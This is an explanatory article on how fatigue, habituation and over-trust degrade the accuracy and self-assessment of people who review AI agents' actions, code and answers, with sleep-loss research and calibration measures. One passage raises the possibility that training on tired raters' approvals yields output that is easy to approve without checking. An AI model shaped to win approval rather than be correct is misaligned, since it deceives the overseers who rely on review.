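# Fatigue and miscalibrated self-assessment among humans who review AI outputs

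## The reviewer's job and the kinds of fatigue

In human review of AI output, a person judges whether something an AI system has written, or is about to do, is acceptable. Companies rely on this review to catch mistakes before they do damage, and some laws require it. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main safeguards and expects overseers to guard against their own tendency to go along with the AI, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

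Fatigue is a fall in the capacity or readiness to perform that comes from lost sleep, the time of day or sustained work, and that sleep or rest reverses. A tired reviewer may miss more faults. Whether they notice depends on their self-assessment, which is their judgement of how well they are performing on a single item or over a whole session. If reviewers always felt their accuracy slipping, they would stop when they ought to, and breaks could handle the problem. Fatigue is harder to manage if accuracy falls but reviewers still think they are performing as well as before.

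### Four review jobs

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. The software can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person's yes or no (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, 2026). Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. On Anthropic's individual and team plans, an automated check now makes most of these decisions. Users can still choose to approve actions by hand, and the software resumes asking them if the check blocks the agent three times in a row or twenty times in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), approving by hand can mean dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the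 middle of other work.

The person approving an agent's request is usually also the person who wants the job done, and the request may show very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The user would have to open the script to judge the request, but nobody makes them. They open it if they think they haven't understood the request, so the check depends on their self-assessment.

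Code review is an older job. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and someone else reads it before it joins the project. Agents now draft a large share of these. Rojas reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026), drawing on GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report (2026), that agents drafted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 on GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code. That was more than 40% of the total. Humans very likely read far fewer than 110 million carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined popular projects and found that 84% of agent-written pull requests had either no recorded review or review only by other agents, though a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

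For reviewers who do read the code, GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a ten-minute routine. The reviewer spends the first minute or two deciding whether the change is narrow or complex, which determines how deeply they review it. Later, they trace the most important piece of logic from input to output. If the change is too large to follow, they ask for a smaller one. The routine depends on reviewers being able to tell whether they have followed the logic or only looked at it.

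Developers train many language models on reviewers' ratings of answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the sort of answer that raters prefer. When a claim seems doubtful, the rater can look it up or just pick the answer that reads well. Mitchell and colleagues worry about what happens when the people giving feedback are tired and accept an explanation because it is fluent. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training could produce more output that is easy to approve without checking. The researchers present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

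Software may mark suspicious areas on a scan or call the scan clear, and a radiologist then looks at the scan and confirms or overrules the result. The radiologist can look again or ask for another opinion. If the reading was wrong, the patient may not find out for months.

In each of these jobs the reviewer decides when to look again, when to pass the item to a colleague (a form of escalation) and when to stop for the day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise when their attention is flagging. This training can only work if flagging attention produces signs that the reviewer can notice.

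### Hits, misses and the missing feedback

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are faulty. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a sound output is a false alarm. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty outputs misses 4, while one who catches 60% misses 8. If the first reviewer also flags 5% of the 980 sound outputs, that adds 49 false alarms.

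Signal detection theory, the standard tool for analysing judgements of this kind, starts from the idea that every item leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, counted in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer flags an item. Both come out of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

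d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. For the reviewer above, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and the criterion is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for sound items.

If the hit rate then drops to 60%, the reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. In that case, if the criterion hasn't changed, d′ has fallen to about 1.9 and there are still 49 false alarms. Or the reviewer may be able to tell them apart as well as before but want more evidence before flagging an output. Then d′ is still 2.5, the criterion has risen to about 2.2, and false alarms drop to about 13.

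| Reviewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 16 | 4 | 49 | 94.7% |
| Less sensitive | 12 | 8 | 49 | 94.3% |
| More reluctant to flag | 12 | 8 | 13 | 97.9% |

Researchers still disagree about which of these happens over a long watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes several recent analyses that attribute more of the decline to changes in the criterion than to changes in sensitivity.

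The reviewer, though, can't see either change. Reviewers hear about false alarms, because the programmer replies that the code is fine or the second radiologist finds nothing. A missed fault goes out among the sound outputs and looks like one of them. The reluctant reviewer in the bottom row is the worrying case. This person lets through twice as many faults as before, but any feedback they receive will be encouraging, because complaints about needless flags have dropped by almost three quarters and a larger share of all their judgements is right.

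The reviewer's confidence in each approval would not give the game away either. Of the outputs that the fresh reviewer passes, 99.6% are sound. For the less sensitive reviewer the figure is 99.1%. Someone who feels almost certain about every item they pass is almost right to, in both conditions. (The match between how often people think they are right and how often they are right is called calibration. How well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is called resolution, and a reviewer could keep much of the one while losing the other.)

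Even prompt feedback would be slow to show how well a reviewer catches faults. An afternoon of 100 outputs would contain two faults on average. With exactly two, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults would catch both 64% of the time, and one who catches 60% would catch both 36% of the time, so one afternoon's score barely helps distinguish the two reviewers.

Errors that a reviewer misses eventually surface, but by then the reviewer has approved many other outputs and is unlikely to connect the error with how they felt at the time. GitHub's guide describes code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for example because it lacks a permission check on a path that no test exercises or has a timing fault that appears only under heavy use. The guide also cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agents' changes added more redundancy and technical debt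 than people's, yet reviewers felt better about approving them.

### Where fatigue comes from

Sleep loss means one or more nights with no sleep (deprivation) or too little (restriction). *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* lists well-replicated effects, including slower responses and more lapses of attention. It also cites evidence that people get worse at detecting and correcting errors the longer they have been awake, which is close to what a reviewer's job involves. Sleep reverses the effect, but a break at the desk doesn't.

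Time of day also affects fatigue, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of sleep loss. *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue* summarises the "two-process model" of sleep, which combines a need for sleep that builds with every hour awake and a daily rhythm driven by an internal clock. Night shifts can separate the two. A reviewer who slept through the afternoon and evening and starts at midnight has little need of sleep at 4 a.m., but is near the low point of the rhythm. A reviewer who has been awake since seven the previous morning is at the same low point and also has a strong need for sleep. In an ordinary office the two are hard to separate, because people have been awake longer later in the day and, usually, at work longer too. *Dynamics in typewriting performance reflect mental fatigue during real-life office work* attributes the reversal of time-of-day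 effects to a night's rest, but the daily rhythm also restarts overnight whether or not anyone sleeps, so it may explain part of the reversal.

Time on task is how long a person has worked at the same task without a break. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Detection dropped steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich and colleagues recount. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare targets the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues describe it as a loss of focus on one particular target, not a drop in general alertness. If so, a reviewer could be wide awake and still experience it. According to the typewriting study, a short break reverses time-on-task effects.

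Review load is the number of items a reviewer has judged since last resting. Two hours on task might include six pull requests or 300 permission prompts. The difficulty of the items also matters. *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction* reports an experiment in which people rated their fatigue about 25% higher in the hard version of a cockpit-style exercise than in the easy version. On a simple baseline task afterwards, the ratings were level again. Fatigue from other work can carry over too. Mangin, Audiffren and colleagues, in *A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* (2022), describe the usual finding that people do worse on a second task when the first was demanding. A programmer who spent the morning on a difficult design problem may already be tired when they start their first review, even though their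 time on that task is zero.

It is not very clear how much rest is enough. *Persistence of Mental Fatigue on Motor Control* describes a study in which people did sums for 30 minutes. Half an hour of complete rest did not remove the effects, and an hour removed only part of them. In another study, people spent an hour on one of three attention tests. After two of the tests, they felt tired for another 50 to 60 minutes, but their vigilance showed no loss half an hour after they finished. The worry about reviewers is the reverse, that their performance will still be impaired after they stop feeling tired. The study does show, though, that how tired people feel and how well they perform can recover at different rates.

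### Things that look like fatigue

A reviewer can get worse over a session without being tired in any of these senses. The practical way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would restore the reviewer's performance.

The remedy for boredom is a change of task. A bored reviewer wants to do something else, and a more interesting item can restore their attention within a minute, without rest. Reviewers can become bored within minutes of starting work, even after a full night's sleep.

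Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. A reviewer looks less carefully at the fiftieth identical dialogue box than at the first, and might well look no more carefully the next morning. Showing the box far less often would help, as would making dangerous requests look different from harmless ones.

Over-trust in automation means relying on an AI system more than its record justifies. It includes automation bias, in which people accept a suggestion even when it is wrong, and complacency, in which they mostly stop checking. Because over-trust comes from a mistaken belief, reviewers need to see the system's actual errors to correct it, and time off won't help.

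Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row lowers the quality of later ones and pushes people towards the easiest option. If so, a break from making decisions should reverse the effect, even if the person does other work during the break. Researchers dispute how far decision fatigue occurs in professional life. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* uses the term for people who switch on a mode that allows every action without asking, because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Some of them may well be worn out, but a fully rested person could make the same choice because the prompts are a nuisance and rarely matter, and more rest would not change that choice.

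Mitchell and colleagues add a slower process, loss of skill. People who hand a task to AI for long enough get worse at the task, and so get worse at judging how well the AI does it. The remedy is regular practice without the AI.

Much of the writing on agents uses the phrase "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines it as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This describes a behaviour that nearly everything above could cause. Rest might often not help, although the phrase suggests it would.

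### The 300th request

A reviewer may approve an agent's 300th request faster than the third for several reasons. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners handle permission requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that drop while approval rates stay the same, as a sign of waning attention. This is a sensible warning sign, but a reviewer who has correctly learned that the agent is reliable would show the same pattern. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish between these explanations, though they differ in other ways.

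| Explanation | Accuracy | Review time | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Falls on unfamiliar and familiar requests alike | Longer and more uneven, unless the reviewer starts cutting checks short | Accuracy and time move back towards where they began |
| Habituation | Falls on requests that resemble earlier ones, holds up on those that look different | Shortens as similar requests pile up | Little lasting change |
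| Justified trust | Stays high on the agent's real requests | Shortens on routine requests but not on odd ones | No change |

Sleep loss makes people slower, so tiredness can explain why a reviewer has sped up only if it has led them to skip part of the check. Existing data do not settle whether tiredness is the cause. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, which looks more like a response to prompts in particular than general exhaustion. However, its paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which could result from either tiredness or habituation.

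The third request is also a poor baseline, because the reviewer is still learning what the project contains and what its commands look like, and anyone gets faster as they learn that. Comparing the 300th request with the 30th would be fairer. A break is a good but imperfect test, because habituation partly wears off when the stimulus is absent for long enough. It tends to return quickly, though, so if a reviewer is careful for ten requests after lunch and then as fast as before, habituation is the more likely explanation. Changing how the requests look, without a break, would test for habituation more directly.

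Justified trust needs the closest look, since it is the one explanation on which nothing has gone wrong. When faults are rare, a sensible reviewer should indeed demand more evidence before flagging. If p is the share of requests that are faulty, the best rule is to flag a request when the evidence favours a fault by more than

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If one item in 50 has a fault, and a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the evidence has to favour a fault by 49 to 1 to justify flagging an item. If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, even odds are enough. If the agent then improves to one fault in 500 and the harms stay the same, the required ratio rises to about 10 to 1. A reviewer can therefore be more relaxed with a better agent, provided that its rare mistakes have not become more harmful. This also affects tests that use planted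 errors, which are known faults placed among the real items as a check. A reviewer who has rightly stopped reading a certain type of routine command will miss a planted error that takes that form, so failing such a test doesn't show that the reviewer was tired.

But reviewers usually estimate p from the number of faults they have caught. If they stop catching faults, request after request seems fine, just as it would if the agent had stopped making them. A tired or habituated reviewer can therefore give the 300th approval sincerely believing that the agent has earned it.

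## How self-assessment is measured

Researchers can test whether people's beliefs about their own accuracy are sound by asking them to make judgements with known answers and say how sure they are, then comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The ability to assess one's own accuracy is part of metacognition, which *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) defines as the mechanisms that let people form beliefs about their own mental operations.

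Metacognition includes monitoring, which is forming a belief about how one is doing, and control, which is acting on that belief. A reviewer who notices that they have read the same function twice without taking it in is monitoring. They exercise control if they then start again, pass the function to a colleague or go home. Monitoring is easier to measure because researchers only have to ask people how they think they are doing, while measuring control requires giving people a way to act on their doubts.

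### A hundred decisions

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 AI-written answers as correct or incorrect, and after each one gives the percentage chance that the judgement is right. When rested, the reviewer gets 90 right and has a mean confidence of 90%. After a bad night's sleep, the same reviewer gets 75 right. In case A, mean confidence is 88%. In case B, it is 75%, but the mean is the same for wrong judgements as for right ones.

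Here is one set of figures that fits, with the judgements sorted by how confident the reviewer was.

| | Rested | Tired, case A | Tired, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements right | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 88% | 75% |
| 40 most confident | 95% sure, 95% right | 95% sure, 85% right | 80% sure, 75% right |
| Middle 40 | 90% sure, 90% right | 85% sure, 75% right | 75% sure, 75% right |
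| 20 least confident | 80% sure, 80% right | 80% sure, 55% right | 65% sure, 75% right |
| Errors among the 20 least confident | 4 of 10 | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The simplest check on calibration is to subtract the percentage correct from the mean confidence. A positive difference indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The difference is zero for the rested reviewer, +13 points in case A, and zero again in case B. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) reports that overconfidence is the usual finding.

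Suppose the reviewer can send 20 judgements to a colleague, who corrects any errors among them. In case B, sending the 20 least certain judgements finds about 5 of the 25 errors, which is no better than picking 20 at random would do on average. The reviewer is calibrated on average, but their doubts don't help them choose what to recheck. In case A, sending the 20 least certain finds 9 errors, even though the reviewer is badly overconfident.

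Cases A and B differ in resolution, which can be measured by drawing one right and one wrong judgement at random and checking which has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. The right judgement has the higher confidence about 66% of the time when the reviewer is rested, 65% in case A and 50% in case B. Researchers call this figure the area under the type 2 ROC curve, where "type 2" refers to judgements about one's own judgements.

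One advantage of case B is that the reviewer's confidence has dropped as far as their accuracy, which gives them good reason to stop for the day. In case A, the reviewer can still pick out doubtful items better than chance but would see little reason to stop.

Some studies combine both qualities in a Brier score. This is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a right judgement counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It breaks down as follows:

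Brier score = p(1 − p) + C − R

C = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group) × (confidence − proportion right)²

R = sum over groups of (share of judgements in the group) × (proportion right − p)²

Here p is the overall proportion right, and each group contains the judgements made with the same stated confidence. C measures miscalibration and R measures resolution. Case A scores 0.1875 + 0.0205 − 0.0120 = 0.1960, and case B scores 0.1875 + 0.0030 − 0 = 0.1905. Case B scores slightly better, although its confidence has no resolution. A study of tired people that reported only this score could easily hide a loss of resolution, which is the loss that matters most for escalation.

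### Three ways to fail

In case A, the reviewer's accuracy falls but their confidence does not. A rule such as "stop when you feel you are slipping" would fail here because the reviewer doesn't notice the decline, so someone else has to measure their accuracy.

In case B, the reviewer's confidence falls but no longer indicates which items are wrong. Escalating the items they are unsure of would take up a colleague's time and find no more errors than a random sample. Having a fresh reviewer check everything, or stopping, would be better. A reviewer can also have both problems, being overconfident and unable to tell which items are wrong.

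The remaining failure is one of control, in which reviewers know their judgement has worsened but carry on. They may have a queue to clear or nobody to hand it to. Confidence ratings can't reveal this failure, because the ratings might be accurate. A researcher would have to let people skip, escalate or stop, and see whether they do so more often as their doubts grow. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) measured monitoring in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, and say it is still an open question whether tired people act on what they know. If they mostly don't, training them to recognise tiredness would achieve very little.

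### Meta-d′

People who get worse at a task should also get worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability called resolution. Someone who guesses on a set of yes-or-no questions gets about half right by luck and can't tell which ones. Researchers want to know whether tired people lose more resolution than their drop in accuracy makes unavoidable.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed meta-d′, a measure based on signal detection theory. An ideal reviewer would be most confident when their suspicion of an item is far above or below the criterion, and least confident when it is close to the criterion.

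An ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion midway between their average suspicion for sound outputs and for faulty ones might report high confidence whenever their suspicion is more than one standard deviation from the criterion. Maniscalco and Lau (2014) calculate in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that this reviewer would be highly confident in 59% of their right judgements and 14% of their wrong ones.

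Now take a real reviewer who also has a d′ of 2 but is highly confident on 50% of right judgements and 18% of wrong ones. An ideal reviewer would produce those percentages with a d′ of only 1.4. The real reviewer's meta-d′ is therefore 1.4. It is the d′ that an ideal reviewer would need in order to give the same pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives a measure called metacognitive efficiency:

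meta-d′ / d′ = 1.4 / 2 = 0.7

A ratio of 1 means that a person uses all the evidence behind a judgement when rating their confidence in it. According to Fleming and Lau, a ratio of 0.7 means that the person fails to use 30% of that evidence in the rating.

The ratio helps a scientist test whether fatigue harms self-monitoring beyond its harm to the task, but it is less useful to an employer. Suppose fatigue lowers d′ from 2 to 1 while the ratio stays at a perfect 1, meaning self-monitoring is as efficient as before. If the reviewer keeps the same rule for reporting high confidence, the number of highly confident errors, which the reviewer would never think to escalate, nearly triples from about 23 to about 67 in every 1,000 judgements.

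Resolution is harder to measure in review of AI output because most of the reviewer's errors are of one kind. The fresh reviewer who checked 1,000 outputs, 20 of them faulty, made 53 wrong judgements, of which 49 were false alarms and four were misses. A measure of resolution across all the judgements would mostly reflect how well the reviewer doubted their mistaken flags, and the misses would hardly affect it. Maniscalco and Lau describe a version of meta-d′ that treats the two answers separately, so researchers can measure resolution for approvals alone. On the same model, an ideal reviewer who passed on the least certain tenth of their approvals for further review, about 94 outputs, would recover two or three of the four misses, while a reviewer with no resolution would usually recover none.

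### One item or a whole session

A manager is more likely to ask reviewers how the afternoon is going than how sure they are about a particular item, and reviewers can base the two answers on different things.

Confidence in a single item depends a good deal on how easy the judgement felt. People tend to assume that quick decisions are correct. Fleming cites experiments in which larger type or brighter pictures of faces made people more confident about remembering what they saw without improving their memory. Ease is probably a poor guide for anyone reviewing a language model's writing, which is usually easy to read whether or not it is true.

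Fatigue can affect this cue directly. Sundelin and colleagues point out that sleep loss makes tasks feel harder, which could lower people's confidence whether or not they are doing worse. This is one way case B could arise. A reviewer who finds the whole afternoon hard trusts all of that afternoon's work less, without noticing a problem with any particular item.

Ratings of a whole session depend more on beliefs about oneself, such as "I'm a careful reader" or "I'm useless after a bad night". Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, distinguish these beliefs from cues that come from doing the task, such as how quickly an answer came. Such a belief may be true in general but misleading about the session being rated.

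The two levels influence each other. *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one answer raises their estimate of the whole exam, and then of their academic ability. *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* found that people could use their confidence in individual answers to estimate their overall performance quite well over short blocks of a visual task, with or without feedback. Their estimates followed chance variations in their accuracy even when the task's difficulty stayed the same.

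In *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias*, about 3,400 people rated their performance on whole rounds of a task. These ratings had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), although confidence in single items did correlate with it. Participants worked at different levels of difficulty, which may have hidden some of the correlation between round ratings and accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on asking people "How did that go?" to check how well they performed.

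It isn't clear whether whole-task ratings are more overconfident than ratings of individual judgements. Sundelin and colleagues cite research that found them more overconfident, while Double and Birney cite research that found them less so. Fleming and Lau note that a single overall rating also can't separate calibration from resolution. If a reviewer rates a poor session highly, the rating doesn't show whether they were reluctant to give a low score or had no idea which judgements were wrong.

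### Measurement traps

Many studies measure resolution by correlating confidence with accuracy. Two common coefficients are phi, an ordinary correlation, and gamma, which is based on ranks. Both change when people become more or less willing to give high confidence ratings, even if their confidence is as informative as before.

Suppose an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 reports high confidence only when the evidence is at least one standard deviation from the criterion. Phi is then 0.33 and gamma is 0.79. If the reviewer instead requires two standard deviations, phi falls to 0.18 and gamma rises to 0.93, although the reviewer has the same information. People typically rate themselves more cautiously after sleep loss, so a study using phi could report that tiredness damages resolution and a study using gamma could report that it improves it, even if only people's use of the scale had changed.

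The same pattern appears in real data. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures and found that higher overall confidence raised phi and lowered gamma. A bias towards one of the two answers had little effect on any measure, but that test used data from only ten people.

Rating scales can also be ambiguous. Sundelin and colleagues asked people to rate their performance from 1 ("very poorly") to 9 ("very well"). Someone who scored 80% and chose 7 might have known their score and thought it deserved a 7, or might have believed they scored 95% on an easy test. Tired people might also mean "good, considering how little I slept". The researchers therefore asked only whether people who scored above the median also rated themselves above the median rating. Asking people for the percentage chance that they are right avoids much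 of this ambiguity, because researchers can compare the answer with how often those people are right.

The same study shows a floor effect, in which scores are already so low that they have little room to fall. Rested people placed themselves on the correct side of the median 59% of the time and sleep-deprived people 55%, while guessing would give 50%. The small difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that a night without sleep doesn't impair self-assessment. A stronger test would use a task on which rested people can judge themselves well.

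Meta-d′ avoids most of the problems with phi and gamma, but it changes with task difficulty. In three datasets Rahnev analyzed, meta-d′ was higher in easier conditions than in harder ones, by an average effect size of 2.47 standard deviations. For the ratio meta-d′/d′, the effect was −0.18. Fatigue makes a task harder, so a drop in meta-d′ among tired people may reflect only lower accuracy on the task. Researchers need to report the ratio or adjust the task to keep accuracy constant.

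The ratio becomes unstable when d′ is small, and Rahnev recommends keeping d′ above 1, or roughly 69% correct on a two-choice task. He also treats 100 judgements per person as a rough minimum. Even with 400, the ratio's reliability from one day to another was only 0.42, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, so a manager could learn very little from one reviewer's ratio on a single day. Real review would require many more judgements, because faults are rare.

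A fall in the ratio doesn't identify its cause, either. Fleming and Lau explain that the ratio can fall because people have lost some of the evidence behind their judgements or because they have become inconsistent in how they use the confidence scale. A tired reviewer might know as much about their errors as before but mean something different by "80%" at five o'clock than at two.

Asking people to rate their confidence can affect how well they perform and how accurately they judge their performance. Double and Birney describe an experiment with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, in which rating confidence in each answer helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt people who were not. In another experiment, people who had rated every item later judged their overall performance less accurately. These effects don't appear in every task, and they were weaker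 when the question used the word "likely" instead of "confident". A team that adds a confidence box to its review form should still check whether reviewers catch as many faults with the box as without it.

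## Sleep loss and self-assessment

People who miss a whole night's sleep usually know that they are doing worse, and some think they are doing worse than they are. A reviewer's sense of how the day is going is therefore not always worthless after a bad night, though safety advice often warns that tired people can't tell how impaired they are. The best-known evidence for that warning is *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, by Van Dongen and colleagues (2003), an experiment in which people slept too little for two weeks. It gives good reason to distrust people's sense of their own tiredness after many short nights. But the National Institutes of Health's press release about the experiment, *SUSTAINED REDUCED SLEEP CAN HAVE SERIOUS CONSEQUENCES* (2003), went further than what the researchers measured when it reported that the participants "were unaware of how impaired they were".

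### Two weeks of short nights

Van Dongen and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. They randomly assigned 35 of them to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept the other 13 awake for three nights in a row. Everyone lived in the laboratory and went without caffeine. Participants took a set of tests every two hours while awake, including the psychomotor vigilance test. In this test, a person spends ten minutes pressing a button as soon as each signal appears, and a response that takes longer than half a second counts as a lapse.

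*Behavioral and Physiological Consequences of Sleep Restriction* (Banks and Dinges, 2007) reports that lapses rose almost linearly over two weeks in both short-sleep groups. On the seventh day, the six-hour group averaged 54 lapses over nine tests, and the four-hour group averaged 70. Ratings of sleepiness rose at first and then barely changed. At the end of the two weeks, when performance was at its worst, people in both groups said they felt only slightly sleepy.

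Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a workplace-scheduling company's summary of the experiment, gives the size of the changes.

| | Six hours in bed, 14 nights | Four hours in bed, 14 nights | No sleep, three nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses by the end | Level of one sleepless night | Level of two sleepless nights | Highest |
| Rise in sleepiness on a seven-point scale | About 1 point | About 1 point | More than 2 points |
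| Course of the sleepiness ratings | Levels off | Levels off | Keeps rising |

The press release likened sleeping four to six hours a night to going up to three days without sleep. This overstates the effect on people who slept six hours, but they still became as impaired as someone who had missed a night of sleep, while feeling about as sleepy as people who were much more impaired.

The researchers described the shape of each curve with an exponent. An exponent of 1 means that every night adds the same amount, and a smaller one means that more of the change comes early. For sleepiness on short nights, the exponent was 0.24. On that curve, just over half of the fortnight's rise has happened after the first night and about 85% after the seventh, compared with 7% and 50% on a straight line. For the people who stayed awake for three nights, the exponent was 0.86, so their ratings kept rising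 as their performance got worse.

Practice may also hide the decline. The participants took a test of quick addition and subtraction many times, and those with eight hours in bed got steadily better at it. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) shows that the four-hour group hardly improved but didn't get worse either. Anyone in that group who compared today's score with last week's would have seen no decline, even though they would have improved with more sleep. Similarly, a reviewer who is short of sleep while learning a new codebase could do as well as they did last week and have no way of knowing that they should be doing better.

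The biggest gap in this evidence is that the comparison uses ratings of sleepiness, and a person can feel only slightly sleepy and still notice that they keep missing the signal. Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021) left studies of sleepiness ratings out of their review, *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, because they regard feeling sleepy and judging one's performance as different things.

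Performance also may not always keep falling. Belenky and colleagues (2003) gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. According to Soon's summary, response speed in the five- and seven-hour groups dropped and then seemed to settle at a lower level, and only the three-hour group got steadily slower. If performance levels off too, a sleepiness rating that levels off is less misleading. In an earlier week-long experiment on restricted sleep, sleepiness ratings changed about a day before performance did, and both were still getting worse in the last two days. The evidence for a widening gap between feeling and performance is therefore strongest for a second week of short nights, and it comes from one laboratory, with 13 people in each short-sleep group.

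### Asking people how well they did

Boardman and colleagues found four studies that compared how people short of sleep rated their own performance with their test scores, most of them after a single night of two to four hours of sleep. In all four, people rated themselves lower when they had slept less, so they had some idea that they were worse, but their ratings were a poor guide to how much worse. In one study, of 32 men in a driving simulator, ratings fell along with performance, but the two were less strongly correlated during sleep loss. In another, the gap between rated and actual performance was largest in people who were short of sleep, although the worst performers judged themselves most accurately.

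Night work adds the effect of the body clock. *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers* compared shift workers when their hours matched their body clocks and when they didn't. When the hours didn't match, they felt sleepier after more than seven hours awake, but they rated their performance about the same in both conditions. These performance ratings had no significant association with any test score. Sleepiness was a much better guide to lapses, and people whose sleepiness rose most also had the largest rise in lapses, with a correlation of 0.85. The p-value of 0.01 implies a sample of only seven or eight people, though, so the exact figure is unreliable. In *Daily circadian misalignment impairs human cognitive performance task-dependently*, sleepiness ratings more than doubled on the first day at the wrong body-clock time and then eased over the following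 days, while ratings of performance hardly changed.

On a first night shift, it may be better to ask reviewers how sleepy they are than how well they are doing. After several short nights in a row, neither answer seems reliable.

Hospital doctors often have both problems at once. Arnedt, Owens and colleagues (2005) tested 34 trainee paediatricians in *Neurobehavioral Performance of Residents After Heavy Night Call vs After Alcohol Ingestion*. During a heavy rotation, the trainees worked through every fourth or fifth night. Compared with a light rotation, they reacted 7% more slowly in tests and pressed a button by mistake 40% more often. Overall, they were about as impaired as they were on a light rotation with a blood alcohol level of 0.04 to 0.05%.

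The trainees' self-ratings in this study correlated with their mistaken button presses and with how steadily they drove in a simulator, but not with their reaction time. These results are more mixed than people sometimes suggest when they cite the study as proof that tired doctors don't know they are impaired. A driver can see the car drift across the lane, but a slowing of less than a fiftieth of a second is too small to feel. Reviewing AI output seems closer to the reaction-time case, because reviewers don't see the faults they miss.

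### Staying awake for days

Sleep loss does not simply remove insight into one's own performance. If it did, people who stayed awake for two or three days should have the least insight, and mostly they don't. Baranski, Pigeau and Angus (1994) kept 16 men awake for 46 hours and had them do sums, rating their confidence in each answer. The men were well calibrated when rested and stayed so without sleep, as Boardman and colleagues report in their review. They also remained more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

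Addition may make people's self-assessment look better than it is, since anyone who loses track of a running total tends to know it. In a later experiment, Baranski (2007) kept 64 people awake for 28 hours and tested them on general knowledge, addition and comparing images. They were about as overconfident about general knowledge when tired as when rested. Judging whether a model's claim about history or tax law is true is more like answering the general-knowledge questions than doing addition. Sleep loss might not change a reviewer's calibration on such claims, which is already poor when the reviewer is rested.

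Boardman, Bei and colleagues (2018), in *The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation*, tested 40 adults during 60 hours without sleep. People judged their decline accurately on the vigilance test, but overestimated it on mental arithmetic, especially when the sums were harder. They may have judged their vigilance well because the standard test displays the reaction time after every response, which is feedback most reviewers never get.

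After two nights of recovery sleep, the same people made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much their vigilance had improved. This might not matter much after a single long stretch awake, because in another experiment, which Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people who had been awake for 88 hours were almost back to normal after two seven-hour nights. But two eight-hour nights were apparently not enough to undo the effects of two weeks of four- or six-hour nights. Someone who sleeps well over a weekend after two weeks of short sleep could feel recovered on Monday and still be impaired.

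The direction of the error varies across the wider literature. Boardman and colleagues' review covers 11 studies of how accurately people estimate their own performance, and seven of them found that sleep loss changed this accuracy on at least one task. Of the 14 tasks where it changed, people underestimated themselves more on six, overestimated themselves more on five and became more accurate on three.

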